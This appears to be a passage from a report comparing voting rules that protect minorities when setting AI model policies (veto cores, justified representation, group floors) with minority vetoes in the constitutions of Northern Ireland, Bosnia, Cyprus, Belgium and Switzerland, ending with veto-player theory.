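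Small samples worked well in simulations. For each of six political topics, a language model wrote 100 statements and ranked them on behalf of 100 invented people with varied backgrounds. Each voting rule used only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. Chooi and colleagues calculated how far the strongest coalition against the selected statement exceeded the size needed to block it. The table gives the averages for abortion, in percentage points of the electorate. A value of zero means no coalition could block the statement.

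| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Borda count (points for each rank) | 0.75 | not reported |
| Schulze rule | 1.08 | not reported |
| Plurality (most first places) | 8.65 | not reported |
| Random statement | 6.09 | 17.51 |
| GPT, given only the topic | 1.03 | 27.75 |
| GPT, given 20 statements and the rankings | 0.30 | 19.80 |
| GPT, given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.30 | 10.65 |

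Plurality did worse than a random choice on all six topics. The Schulze rule offers minorities no guarantee, but its average was about one point on abortion and at most 0.4 points on the other topics. The case for replacing the Schulze rule therefore depends more on rare bad outcomes than on its usual performance.

The language model wrote good common-ground statements for mixed voters but poor ones for conservative voters. When it was given only the topic, conservative coalitions could block its statements on abortion more easily than a random statement. Giving the model descriptions of the voters helped, but veto by consumption still did far better. A developer that skips the vote and asks a model to write a rule everyone can accept may therefore fail the communities whose views differ most from the model's. All the voters in this experiment were simulated, although the five conventional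 voting methods came out in the same order on real rankings from elections and surveys.

### Deciding on each rule separately

Moulin's core is a way to choose one winner, but a consultation can adopt any number of model policies. Dong and colleagues, whose theorem characterises overall thresholds, also developed veto rules that judge each option separately. Voters rank the options and say which ones they find acceptable. In the Disapproval Veto Core, a coalition S blocks an option c if two conditions hold:

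- All members of S prefer the same set of other options to c, and this set is more than a share 1 − |S|/n of all options.
- No member of S finds c acceptable.

Rankings alone cannot show whether a voter objects to an option. A voter who would accept every option still has to rank one last, and the second condition prevents that ranking from helping to block the option.

This rule can still adopt an option that nobody accepts. Suppose ten people consider eleven wordings. Nine people accept each of the first ten wordings, and the remaining person finds it unacceptable and ranks it last. That person is different for each wording. Nobody accepts the eleventh wording, and everyone ranks it second to last. Each person can veto one wording, so the ten popular wordings are all vetoed and only the eleventh remains in both Moulin's core and the Disapproval Veto Core.

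The Approval-Weighted Veto Core deals with such cases by comparing the coalition with the number of people who accept c, not with the whole electorate. If a(c) people accept it, the first condition becomes

|S| / a(c) > 1 − (share of options that all of S prefer to c)

An option that nobody accepts is automatically rejected. In the example with eleven wordings, the rule blocks all of them and leaves the default in place. This is a serious drawback of protecting each individual, since ten of the wordings had 90% support. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that adopting those ten could be reasonable where less than proportional protection is enough.

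The table shows what share of the options a united group can exclude when everyone else accepts all of them.

| Group's share of voters | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2.04% |
| 10% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 30% | 42.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

The weighted rule gives small groups almost the same veto as the unweighted one, but it never adopts an option that more than half of the voters find unacceptable. Doubling everyone's veto would also guarantee this, but it would double the power of the smallest groups. Unlike approval weighting, doubling could also let an option pass because one more opponent joined the vote, since a newcomer who does not share the coalition's ranking reduces the coalition's share of the electorate.

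The earlier proposal, which 90% of group A and 25% of group B support, shows how these rules differ from a floor. It has 705 supporters, and 225 members of B do not accept it. Suppose the list has 20 proposals and only these 225 people share a ranking.

| Proposals that all 225 prefer to this one | Disapproval Veto Core | Approval-Weighted Veto Core | Group floor of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 of 20 | adopted | adopted | blocked |
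| 15 of 20 | adopted | blocked | blocked |
| 16 of 20 | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Under the veto cores, unlike under the floor, the 225 people would have the same power if they were spread over both groups.

Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. In one of them, OpenAI's CoVal, people ranked four AI answers to an ethical prompt and could flag answers as unacceptable. The table shows the number of votes in which a simple majority threshold adopted at least one option that a coalition could block under the Disapproval Veto Core.

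| Dataset | Votes | Votes with an option a minority could block |
|---|---|---|
| CoVal (AI answers to ethical prompts) | 319 | 50 |
| Synthetic elections | 600 | 115 |
| Political elections | 9 | 0 |
| Priorities for kidney transplants | 60 | 37 |
| Moral Machine (dilemmas for self-driving cars) | 60 | 0 |

Each prompt in CoVal had only four answers, so a minority could block an answer only if more than a quarter of the voters found it unacceptable and ranked it below the other three. For about one prompt in six, a minority could block an answer that at least half of the voters accepted. A majority threshold can therefore override a sizeable, united minority on real questions about AI behaviour.

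The Disapproval Veto Core had the opposite weakness. For 52 of the 319 CoVal prompts, it adopted an answer with less than 50% approval, and it adopted such options in every political, kidney and Moral Machine vote. The Approval-Weighted Veto Core avoided both problems, as its definition guarantees, and still adopted roughly as many options as the majority threshold. These figures concern existing options, which software had generated at random in two of the datasets.

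### Representation in a set of statements

Justified representation instead protects minorities by giving them a place in the set of selected statements. If n people vote and the organiser selects k statements, then in any group of at least n/k people who all agree with some statement, at least one member must agree with a selected statement. With 1,000 participants and ten selected statements, this applies to any 100 people who all agree with the same statement. The organiser needs only agree and disagree votes, not group labels.

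Justified representation does not let the 100 people block a statement they object to. In *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026) explain when this matters by comparing a buffet with a code of conduct. A guest who finds one good dish can ignore the others, but people bound by a code have to follow all of it. Rules for an AI model are closer to the code, because a user cannot ignore a principle that the developer has trained the model on.

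The set can even contain statements that contradict each other, which is a strength when the aim is to report what the public thinks. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) used a language model to condense 100 people's views on abortion policy into five statements. They applied a stricter version of justified representation, which matches each statement to an equal share of the participants. In a second sample of 100 US residents, 84 said their matched statement captured their view excellently or exceptionally. But a model cannot follow five conflicting statements, so somebody would still have to turn them into rules.

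The plain version of justified representation can also give a misleading picture. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) gives an example in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A set with one statement for each opinion satisfies justified representation but gives both opinions equal space.

Requiring representation may lower the quality of the selected statements by some other measure. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* calculates this cost as the best total score without the requirement divided by the best total score with it. In the worst case, when the score is minimum group support, the ratio is k, so a set of ten statements could lose nine tenths of its score. But if the users fall into γ groups, and the members of each group all agree with at least one common statement, the ratio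 is at most

k / (k − γ)

One statement per group is then enough for representation, and the organiser can choose the remaining k − γ statements by score. With two groups, the ratio is at most 1.25 for ten statements and at most 1.03 for 75, the number in the public constitution from the Anthropic experiment.

The measured loss of cross-group support was also small. The researchers used partly predicted votes to select eight comments for each of ten questions about campus protests. When they ranked comments by minimum support across left, centre and right, 15% of participants agreed with none of the eight. Adding the representation requirement reduced this to 4%, and the average ratio was 1.06. Organisers can therefore include unusual views in a report with little loss of cross-group support, though other groups may reject any of the added statements.

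Aziz and colleagues extend the proportional veto to sets of fixed size, so that no group has to accept too many rules it dislikes. An organiser can build such a set by choosing a winner from Moulin's core, removing it from the options and repeating. No known method can check a finished set quickly in every case, so outsiders may be unable to audit a long list of rules chosen another way.

### Comparison with a group floor

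The veto cores require participants to rank the options, while a group floor requires only agree or disagree votes. Ranking is a problem mainly for participants in large open consultations. Nobody can rank the 275 statements that remained after moderation in the Anthropic experiment, but ranking four finished drafts takes a few minutes. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) shows that converting agree and disagree votes into rankings by breaking ties arbitrarily can produce a winner that nobody supports.

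One proposal gives voters veto power based only on which options they approve, with more power for those who approve a larger share. If every member of a group approves at least 80% of the options, its best rule ensures that any such group larger than 20% of the electorate contains someone who approves the winner. Choosing the option with the most approvals guarantees this only for groups larger than 55.6%. The rule suits people who accept most options and object to a few. It gives little protection to someone who approves almost none of them, and it selects a single winner, so it cannot decide separately on each of 275 statements.

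Another weakness is that the veto depends on which options are on the list. Suppose 30 of 100 people rank one wording last of four and find it unacceptable, while the other 70 accept it. The 30 can block it under any of the veto cores because they prefer three of the four options, or 75%, to it. If somebody then adds six absurd wordings that everyone ranks at the bottom, the 30 prefer only three of ten options to it and can no longer block it, even though nobody's opinion of the original four has changed.

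This is a defect for minorities and for anyone who distrusts the person compiling the list, because it gives moderators and developers a power similar to deciding how people are divided into groups. Discarding options that almost nobody accepts before the ranking would stop this trick, but a list could still contain many versions of a position that the minority dislikes slightly more than option a. Chooi and colleagues say the distribution of statements has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest generating statements from the viewpoints of randomly chosen participants, which would take some of this power away from the developer.

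How much a small group can block also depends on how many options are on the list. The table shows how many options a united group among 1,000 voters can veto under Moulin's formula.

| People who agree | Vetoes with 10 options | Vetoes with 275 options |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 0 | 27 |
| 300 | 2 | 82 |

With ten options, a group of 2% has no veto, which benefits the majority because a few people cannot block a popular rule. With 275 options decided separately, however, any four people who agree to rank the same statement last and call it unacceptable can remove it under the Disapproval Veto Core, even if the other 996 support it. They might coordinate to do so, and Dong and colleagues leave open how well their rules work when people vote strategically.

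Five vetoes among 275 statements may still not protect a group of 2%, because its members have to agree on which few statements are worst. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 participants use screen readers, and a proposed rule would make the model's answers harder for them to use. They can block it only if they all prefer the same 270 other statements to it. If some object more strongly to statements about religion and others to statements about politics, they may be unable to block it. A floor of 50% support among screen-reader users would let any 11 of them block the rule, whatever they thought of the other statements, but the organiser would have to name them as a group before the vote.

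## Group vetoes in five constitutions

Some constitutions name groups in advance and let each one block decisions. Countries have used such vetoes for decades, but AI consultations have barely tried them. Most voters in these systems are politicians, who can bargain with one another. In Northern Ireland, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Cyprus under its 1960 constitution, a group can block a decision outright. Belgium lets groups veto some laws and delay others, and Switzerland requires a majority of its cantons but gives no single canton a veto.

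### Northern Ireland's voting rules

The Belfast Agreement of 1998 set up an Assembly in which unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland, share power alongside members designated as Other. Some decisions, such as the budget, always need cross-community support, which *Part I Preliminary* of the Northern Ireland Act 1998 defines in two ways:

- Parallel consent is a majority of the members voting, a majority of the nationalists voting and a majority of the unionists voting.
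- The weighted majority is 60% of the members voting, 40% of the nationalists voting and 40% of the unionists voting.

A proposal can pass by either parallel consent or weighted majority. Parallel consent requires a simple majority overall and a floor of just over 50% in each of two designated groups, unionists and nationalists. The weighted majority lowers the group floor to 40% but requires 60% support overall. Suppose 40 unionists, 40 nationalists and 20 Others vote, and 18 unionists, 36 nationalists and 8 Others support a proposal. It fails parallel consent because only 45% of unionists support it, but it passes by weighted majority with 62 votes. If three of the Others who supported it voted against it instead, it would have 59 votes and fail both tests.

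Members can also demand cross-community support for other votes through a petition of concern. The *Northern Ireland Act 1998* originally required 30 signatures and allowed petitions on any subject. The Belfast Agreement called for a special committee to check whether the disputed measure met equality requirements, unless a cross-community vote decided otherwise. The human rights organisation CAJ (2021) told Parliament that no petition had ever led the Assembly to convene this committee. In practice, the signatories did not have to convince anyone that the measure would harm their community.

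### What the petitions blocked

| Period | Petitions of concern |
|---|---|
| December 1999 to October 2002 | 7 |
| 2007 to 2011 | 33 |
| 2011 to 2016 | 115 |

The first figure comes from the legal scholar Alex Schwartz and the second from the Northern Ireland Assembly's research service. The third is a count by the news site The Detail, which matched signatures to parties by hand because the Assembly does not record who tables a petition.

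The petition totals exaggerate the number of disputes, since members often tabled a separate petition against each amendment to a bill. According to The Detail's *Stormont's petition of concern used 115 times in five years*, the 115 petitions concerned 31 bills and motions, and 84% of the petitions concerned 14 bills. Schwartz (2014), in *Petitions of Concern*, made a similar correction for 2007 to March 2013, which reduced the count from 49 to 32.

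Unionists and nationalists both used the veto. By September 2013, unionists had tabled 34 of the 61 petitions, nationalists 25, and members of both blocs together two, according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Official Report (Hansard)* (2013). The balance then shifted towards the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP), the only party with at least 30 members, which tabled 82 of the 115 petitions from 2011 to 2016 by itself. The political scientist Professor Tonge told a parliamentary committee that members clearly used the petition as a veto in those years, and that the DUP often acted alone (Hansard's *Northern Ireland (Ministers, Elections and Petitions of Concern) Bill (First sitting) Debate* (2021)).

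The best-known case is same-sex marriage. On 2 November 2015, the Assembly voted 53 to 52 for a motion calling on the Executive, Northern Ireland's government, to table legislation. BuzzFeed News' *Northern Ireland Blocks Same-Sex Marriage For The Fifth Time* (2015) lists the supporters as 41 nationalists, four unionists and eight Others. Because of a petition of concern, the motion needed cross-community support. It fell far short of a unionist majority, and its overall support of 50.5% was too low for a weighted majority. The Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2015) record it as defeated on a cross-community vote.

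The Assembly had voted on same-sex marriage four times before, each time without a majority in favour. The closest result was 47 to 49 in April 2015, according to the International Bar Association's *Northern Ireland*. The veto changed the result of only one of the five votes, and that motion would not have changed the law by itself. The UK Parliament legislated for same-sex marriage in 2019, when the Assembly was not functioning, and it became legal in January 2020.

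London also ended the deadlock over welfare reform. In 2015, the DUP used petitions against 47 amendments to a welfare bill. Sinn Féin and the Social Democratic and Labour Party (SDLP), the two main nationalist parties, then used one to stop the bill at its final stage. The parties agreed on revised reforms that November, and the House of Commons approved the legislation.

Schwartz argues that the veto exists to protect distinctive community interests in decisions on language, culture and symbols, the legacy of the conflict, and the institutions that the Belfast Agreement created. He found in 2014 that most petitions fitted this purpose, but that nearly every party had also used one for something else. For example, Sinn Féin, the Alliance Party and the Greens used a petition in 2013 against an amendment that would have further criminalised abortion, and the DUP used petitions against changes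 to a planning bill. Members also used petitions to protect one another from punishment. The Assembly's standards commissioner told The Detail that petitions had spared three of the five members found guilty of misconduct since September 2012 from any sanction.

The veto's effect on the Assembly's output is harder to judge. Schwartz calculated that the Assembly had passed 86 laws since 2007, only 15 fewer than the Scottish Parliament, which has wider powers and no such veto. This is evidence against general paralysis, but the comparison ends before the heaviest use of petitions in 2015. It also leaves out bills that nobody introduced because a veto seemed certain, and Schwartz says nobody can know how large that effect is.

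### The 2022 reform and its first tests

In the 2020 deal New Decade, New Approach, Northern Ireland's parties promised to use petitions of concern only as a last resort. The Northern Ireland Office's *The First Report on the Use of the Petition of Concern Mechanism* (2020) found that members had lodged none in the first six months, although the pandemic also reduced the number of sittings.

Parliament put the main reforms into law in 2022. Under the new section on *Petitions of concern*, the 30 signatories must come from at least two parties or include independents. Thirty members must confirm the petition after 14 days. Otherwise, the vote needs only an ordinary majority. Members can no longer use a petition to block sanctions for misconduct or the first vote on a bill's general principles.

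By then, the DUP could no longer act alone. The Assembly shrank from 108 to 90 members in 2017 while the requirement stayed at 30 signatures, and no party has won 30 seats since.

The law also required the Assembly to bar petitions against motions with no legal or procedural effect, such as the 2015 motion on same-sex marriage. In January 2026, the Assembly still had no standing orders to enforce this, and it allowed a petition against a non-binding motion on observer status in the European Union, as the SDLP's *O’Toole* (2026) complained. A seminar report from December 2026, Slugger O'Toole's *Has Northern Ireland’s community veto problem been solved?* (2026), lists such motions as excluded, but says that committee scrutiny of petitions on equality grounds is still missing.

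In November 2026, the DUP and the Ulster Unionist Party (UUP) used the reformed veto against a bill that would have required the Department of Education to prepare a workforce plan for Irish-language schools. The DUP tabled the petition, and the UUP supplied the signatures from a second party. On 24 November, 43 of the 73 members present supported the bill, but it fell for lack of cross-community support, as Tuairisc.ie's *Bille Gaelscolaíochta Shinn Féin caite i dtraipisí i ndiaidh vóta i Stormont* reports. One more vote would have brought overall support to 60%, but the bill would still have needed support from 40% of the unionists.

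Slugger O'Toole's *Weekly Bulletin 14/11/26* (2026) gives both sides' reasons. Pat Sheehan of Sinn Féin, who had introduced the bill, called the petition an abuse of a mechanism meant to protect minorities. The UUP's leader replied that the bill duplicated work already under way and cost too much. The DUP's leader linked the petition to Sinn Féin's "arrogance" in an unrelated dispute over a parade.

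Schwartz thinks a veto is legitimate on some subjects, including language, but here the veto stopped a measure for Irish speakers. He now proposes presuming that a petition on such a subject is valid unless the petition's opponents show that the measure would do another community no appreciable harm. He suggested that the petition against the schools bill might fail this test. He expects that judges would probably have to supervise the test's use to some extent.

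### Members who belong to neither bloc

In the Northern Ireland Assembly, members designated as Other count towards the overall majority in a cross-community vote, but no minimum of support is required from them as a group. Schwartz's *How unfair is cross-community consent?* (2010) shows that the rules reduce these members' influence, but that critics exaggerate when they say the members' votes never count.

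Schwartz modelled an Assembly similar to the one elected in 2007, with each party voting as a bloc and all the Others treated as one party. The table shows each party's chance of casting a decisive vote if every combination of party votes is equally likely.

| Rule | DUP (36 seats) | Sinn Féin (28) | UUP (18) | SDLP (16) | Others (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 56% | 44% | 31% | 19% | 19% |
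| Parallel consent | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weighted majority | 44% | 44% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

Under parallel consent, the DUP and Sinn Féin can pass any proposal together, and no proposal can pass without both. The smaller unionist and nationalist parties lose at least as much influence as the Others. The 6% in the last row also disappears in practice, because the law accepts either test and any proposal that reaches the weighted majority in this model has the support of both large parties, so it already has parallel consent.

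The balance has since changed. The Alliance Party, which designates as Other, has become the third-largest party. In the update that Schwartz presented in December 2026, it loses about 41 percentage points of absolute voting power under the cross-community rules, and only the DUP gains. So a floor that covers only the groups from an old conflict becomes less fair as more people stop identifying with those groups.

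### Periods without a government

A separate veto has done more damage than the petition of concern. The First Minister and deputy First Minister hold office jointly, so if one resigns, the other loses office too. Since 2007, one has come from the largest unionist party and the other from the largest nationalist party. Either party can bring down the government by withdrawing its minister and refusing to nominate a replacement.

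Sinn Féin withdrew from Northern Ireland's power-sharing government in January 2017 after a scandal over a renewable heating scheme, and the government did not return for three years. The DUP withdrew in February 2022 in protest at trade rules agreed after Brexit, and stayed out for two years. An earlier break, from October 2002 to May 2007, began when the UK government suspended the institutions amid allegations of republican spying. Northern Ireland has lacked a working power-sharing government for more than a third of the time since December 1999.

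The 2022 reform left this power in place. In October 2026, two DUP politicians urged their party to withdraw its deputy First Minister to force out Sinn Féin's First Minister, according to The Irish Times' *Second DUP politician calls for collapse of Stormont* (2026). Restricting a group's veto over individual proposals is therefore of limited use if the group can stop the whole process by leaving it.

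### Bosnia and Herzegovina

The Dayton peace agreement of 1995, which ended the war in Bosnia, contains the country's constitution. It divides the state into two entities: the mainly Bosniak and Croat Federation and the mainly Serb Republika Srpska. It also names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as constituent peoples. Opposition from either an entity or a constituent people can block a law.

The territorial veto is called entity voting. Under Article IV of the constitution, a law needs a majority in both chambers of parliament, and members should try to ensure that the majority includes at least one third of the votes from each entity. If it doesn't, the chamber's leaders have three days to find a compromise. If that fails, a majority is enough unless at least two thirds of the members from either entity vote against the law. The House of Representatives has 28 members from the Federation and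 14 from Republika Srpska, so 10 members from Republika Srpska can block a law that the other 32 members support. In the House of Peoples, which has 15 members, four of the five from Republika Srpska can do the same.

The second veto belongs to the three peoples, each of which has five delegates in the House of Peoples. If three of a people's delegates declare a proposal destructive of that people's vital interest, it needs a majority of the delegates voting from each people to pass. If a majority of another people's delegates disputes the claim, a commission with one delegate from each people has five days to settle the matter. If it fails, the case goes to the Constitutional Court. Schwartz explains that the Court decides whether a vital interest is at issue and whether the proposal threatens it.

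He reported in 2014 that delegates very rarely used the vital interest veto, and suggested that the Court's review was part of the reason. He relied on Birgit Bahtić-Kunrath's 2011 article *Of veto players and entity-voting*, a study of gridlock in Bosnian reforms. Another likely reason is that Serb politicians do not need the vital interest veto while they have entity voting, which requires no claim of harm, involves no court and can block a law on any subject. Croats, who made up about 15% of the population in the 2013 census, have too few representatives to provide two thirds of the Federation's members, so they depend on the House of Peoples for a veto.

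Members of the three-person presidency have a similar power. A member who loses a vote can declare the decision destructive to a vital interest of his entity. The decision fails if two thirds of the relevant group in an entity's legislature confirm the objection within ten days.

When Bosnian politicians cannot agree, the High Representative, an international official who oversees the peace agreement, can decide for them. Since 1997, the High Representative has had the power to impose laws and dismiss officials, and in 1998 used it to impose a national flag after parliament failed to agree on one. This power kept the state working, but it also let politicians refuse an unpopular compromise and leave the decision to somebody else. It also depends on politicians obeying the decisions. In February 2025, a court there convicted Milorad Dodik, then president of Republika Srpska, of defying them.

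### Sejdić and Finci

Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution reserves the presidency and the House of Peoples for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. The nearly 4% of people who did not identify with any of these groups in the 2013 census cannot stand for either and have no veto.

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged their exclusion at the European Court of Human Rights. In December 2009, the Court ruled that it was discriminatory. The Court accepted that power-sharing had served the legitimate aim of restoring peace, and it did not require Bosnia to abandon it. But it held that there were ways to share power without automatically excluding people from outside the three peoples.

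Further cases revealed other gaps in the categories. The Court ruled for Azra Zornić, who refused to declare membership of any people, in 2014, and for Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak in Republika Srpska, where only a Serb can win the presidency seat, in 2016. A voter, Slaven Kovačević, then complained that the rules kept him from voting for the candidates who best represented him. A chamber of the Court agreed in 2023, but the Grand Chamber declared his application inadmissible in June 2025.

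Sixteen years after the first judgment, Bosnia's parliament had not changed the rules. A constitutional amendment needs two thirds of the votes in the House of Representatives and the consent of the House of Peoples, and entity voting also applies. Some of the politicians who would have to agree to open the reserved seats to others hold those seats themselves. An organiser who requires a minimum of support from certain groups could face the same problem if adding another group required the consent of the existing ones.

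### Cyprus from 1960 to 1963

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, about 18% of its people were Turkish Cypriots and most of the rest were Greek Cypriots. The constitution defined the two communities by origin, language, culture and religion. Smaller groups, such as Armenians and Maronites, had to join one of the two and chose the Greek community.

Under Cyprus's 1960 constitution, Turkish Cypriots elected 15 of the 50 members of the House of Representatives. Article 78 required any law on taxes or municipalities, and any change to the electoral law, to win separate majorities among the Greek Cypriot and Turkish Cypriot members who voted. Eight Turkish Cypriot members could block a tax that the other 42 members supported. The Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president could each veto laws on foreign affairs, defence and security.

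This list of subjects is much narrower than the scope of a petition of concern, but Turkish Cypriot representatives still used the veto as leverage. The constitution promised Turkish Cypriots 30% of public service posts, and by 1961 they were concerned that the government was filling this quota too slowly. Schwartz recounts that their representatives blocked new tax laws needed to replace expiring ones. President Makarios had officials apply the old laws anyway, and argued that the Turkish members could not use a veto over taxes to bargain for unrelated demands.

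The two communities also disagreed about separate municipalities and whether to mix Greek and Turkish soldiers in the army. In November 1963, Makarios proposed 13 constitutional changes, which would have abolished the separate majorities and both leaders' vetoes. Fighting broke out in December, and the Turkish Cypriots' participation in the government ended.

Greek Cypriots have generally argued that outside powers imposed an unworkable constitution, that a small minority used it to block the state's finances and force concessions, and that Turkish Cypriot officials then abandoned their posts. Turkish Cypriots have generally replied that the majority never meant to honour the guarantees. In their account, the tax veto was their only means of enforcing the promised quota, and violence drove them out of the government.

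The accounts agree that Cyprus's constitution had no procedure for a state left without a valid tax law. After 1963, the House passed laws without its Turkish members, and in 1964 the Supreme Court accepted this as necessary. The veto had protected Turkish Cypriots only while the majority was willing to obey it. Requiring a minimum of support from every group in an AI consultation would likewise depend on the developer, who could train a model on a blocked rule unless a law or contract prevented it.

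### Belgium

Members of Belgium's parliament belong to a Dutch or a French language group, usually according to where they were elected. Article 4 of the constitution requires a special majority for certain laws, including most that divide power between the federal state and its regions and communities. Such a law needs a majority of each group to be present, a majority of the votes in each group, and at least two thirds of all votes.

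If 90 Dutch speakers and 60 French speakers vote, which is close to the actual balance, 90 Dutch-speaking votes and 10 French-speaking ones would meet the two-thirds requirement. The group requirement raises the number of French-speaking votes needed to 31. This veto is absolute, but it has not stopped large reforms. Since the 1970s, Belgium has used special majorities to turn a centralised state into a federation, often after long negotiations that combined demands from both sides.

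For ordinary bills, the constitution provides a weaker protection, the alarm bell procedure in Article 54. Three quarters of a language group can sign a motion stating that a bill could seriously damage relations between the communities. Parliament then suspends the bill and refers it to the cabinet, which, apart from the prime minister, has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers. The cabinet has 30 days to give its opinion and can propose amendments. Parliament can then pass the bill by an ordinary majority. A group can use the procedure only once per bill, and not for budgets or laws that need a special majority.

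If there are 60 French-speaking members, 45 would have to sign to delay an ordinary bill, but 30 votes against are enough to defeat a special law. The signature threshold makes it hard for a single party to use the alarm procedure for its own purposes, whereas the DUP could do so on its own with a petition.

French speakers have used the procedure twice, in 1985 over higher education in the province of Limburg and in 2010 over the electoral district of Brussels-Halle-Vilvoorde. The district let French speakers in some Flemish suburbs vote for Brussels candidates, and Flemish parties wanted to split it. In 2010, the cabinet that should have mediated had already resigned over the same dispute. Belgium then held an election and took 541 days to form a new government. The parties agreed to split the district in return for concessions, including extra money for Brussels and special voting rights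 in six suburban municipalities.

Two uses are too few to show how well the alarm bell works, although its existence may have led governments to negotiate earlier. The 2010 case shows that referring a dispute to a mediator only works if the mediator can still act. When the mediator is a coalition cabinet, the most serious disputes are the most likely to disable it.

### Switzerland

Under Articles 140 and 142 of the Swiss constitution, an amendment needs a majority of the people voting and a majority of the cantons. The popular vote in each canton decides that canton's vote. Twenty cantons have one vote and six have half a vote, for a total of 23, so an amendment needs at least 12. It can pass even if every voter in several cantons rejects it.

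In ten of the several hundred national votes held in Switzerland between 1866 and 2020, a majority of voters approved the proposal but a majority of cantons did not. In 2013, an amendment on family policy failed although 54.3% of voters supported it. In November 2020, the responsible business initiative, which would have made Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses and environmental damage abroad, won 50.7% of the vote but only 8.5 cantons. It was the second popular initiative to fail in this way, after one on tenant and consumer protection in 1955.

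Parliament had prepared a milder law in case the initiative failed, and this law took effect in 2022, after the initiative's defeat in 2020. It requires large companies to report on their impact and some companies to check for child labour and conflict minerals. Organisers of an AI consultation could similarly announce in advance which weaker rule will apply if a proposal fails.

Swiss cantons are a poor match for most minorities. The cantons where most people speak French have six votes and Italian-speaking Ticino has one, so they cannot reach the 11.5 votes needed to block an amendment without help from German-speaking cantons. Small rural cantons gain the most, since Uri has the same single vote as Zurich, which has more than 40 times as many people. The double majority can also work against people who cannot vote. In 1994, most voters approved easier naturalisation for young foreigners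 who had grown up in Switzerland, but the cantons blocked it.

### The five systems compared

In Northern Ireland and Bosnia, an authority outside the vote settled some of the hardest disputes. Cyprus had no such authority that both sides accepted. An AI developer could also settle disputes between groups, but it would not be an outsider, because the rule that applies when they fail to agree is its own.

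| System | What blocks a decision | Scope | Definition of groups | Way out of deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Ireland, petition of concern | 30 signatures, then a vote without cross-community support | Most votes in the Assembly | Members' own designation | Negotiation, or legislation by the UK Parliament |
| Bosnia, entity voting | Two thirds of either entity's members in a chamber | All laws | Territory | Three-day commission, or a law imposed by the High Representative |
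| Bosnia, vital interest veto | A claim by three of a people's five delegates, then no majority in one of the three peoples | Vital interests, which the constitution does not list | Ethnicity | Five-day commission, then the Constitutional Court |
| Cyprus, separate majorities | No majority among either community's members | Taxes, municipalities, electoral law | Origin, language, culture and religion | None |
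| Belgium, special laws | No majority in either language group, or under two thirds overall | Mainly the structure of the state | Language group in parliament | Further negotiation |
| Belgium, alarm bell | Signatures from three quarters of a language group, which only delay a bill | Ordinary bills except budgets | Language group in parliament | Cabinet opinion within 30 days, then an ordinary vote |
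| Switzerland, double majority | At least 11.5 of 23 cantonal votes | Constitutional amendments | Canton of residence | Ordinary legislation or a new proposal |

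## What comparative studies say about vetoes, deadlock and peace

The five constitutions differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of their vetoes. Political scientists have looked for patterns across many more countries, but most of their studies measure power sharing as a whole, which includes vetoes and any other arrangement that gives several groups a part in governing.

### Whether vetoes reassure or provoke

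The case for group vetoes goes back to the political scientist Arend Lijphart. In 1977 he recommended that divided societies combine a coalition of all the main groups, proportional shares of seats and posts, self-government for each group in its own affairs, and a mutual veto. *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (McCulloch, 2017) quotes his three reasons for expecting groups to use the veto rarely: a group that blocks others' proposals invites them to block its own, having the veto makes a group feel secure, so it seldom needs to use it, and every group can see that constant vetoes would bring government to a halt.

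Donald Horowitz, Lijphart's best-known critic, expects leaders to behave differently. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) draws on his work to argue that a veto protecting vital interests gives parties a reason to present more and more issues as vital. Other critics add that ethnic parties compete to be the toughest defender of their group, so a leader who compromises may lose votes to a rival who refuses. They also argue that permanent rights for each group give politicians a reason to keep the groups apart.

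The two sides disagree about whether leaders have more to fear from deadlock or from rivals within their own group, and the classic cases do not settle this. The overview *Power sharing* lists eight countries that had, to some degree, Lijphart's four features, including a minority veto. Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium had long periods of stable democracy, while Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia did not.

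To check for overuse in Northern Ireland, McCulloch sorted the 33 topics of petitions of concern, a form of veto, between 2011 and 2016. About 70% concerned the kind of vital interest that other constitutions list, such as language, education or symbols. Another 12% were equality issues with no unionist or nationalist side, such as same-sex marriage, and 18% were neither. She concludes that critics have somewhat overstated the abuse. But the categories depend on her own judgement, because members rarely mentioned a vital interest when they debated a petition. Also, by her count, almost a third of the topics fell outside the veto's purpose.

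### How veto players limit change

George Tsebelis developed a more general theory for any system in which several actors must agree. A veto player is a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy. According to Ganghof (2003), all such theories share the idea that an actor with a veto will use it to further her own interests. Tsebelis predicts that policy changes less when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart.

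Suppose a scale runs from 0, where a model never adds warnings to medical advice, to 100, where it always does, and the default is 10. A veto player whose ideal is 30 accepts any rule between 10 and 50, because all of these are closer to 30 than the default is. One whose ideal is 70 accepts anything above 10.

| Ideals of the veto players | Rules that can replace a default of 10 |
|---|---|
| 70 | 10 to 100 |
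| 30 and 70 | 10 to 50 |
| 30, 50 and 70 | 10 to 50 |
| 15, 30 and 70 | 10 to 20 |
| 5 and 70 | none |

Adding a veto player never widens the range of possible changes. But the number of veto players matters less than the distance between their positions. If two players are at 30 and 70 on a policy scale, for example, adding a third at 50 does not change that range.

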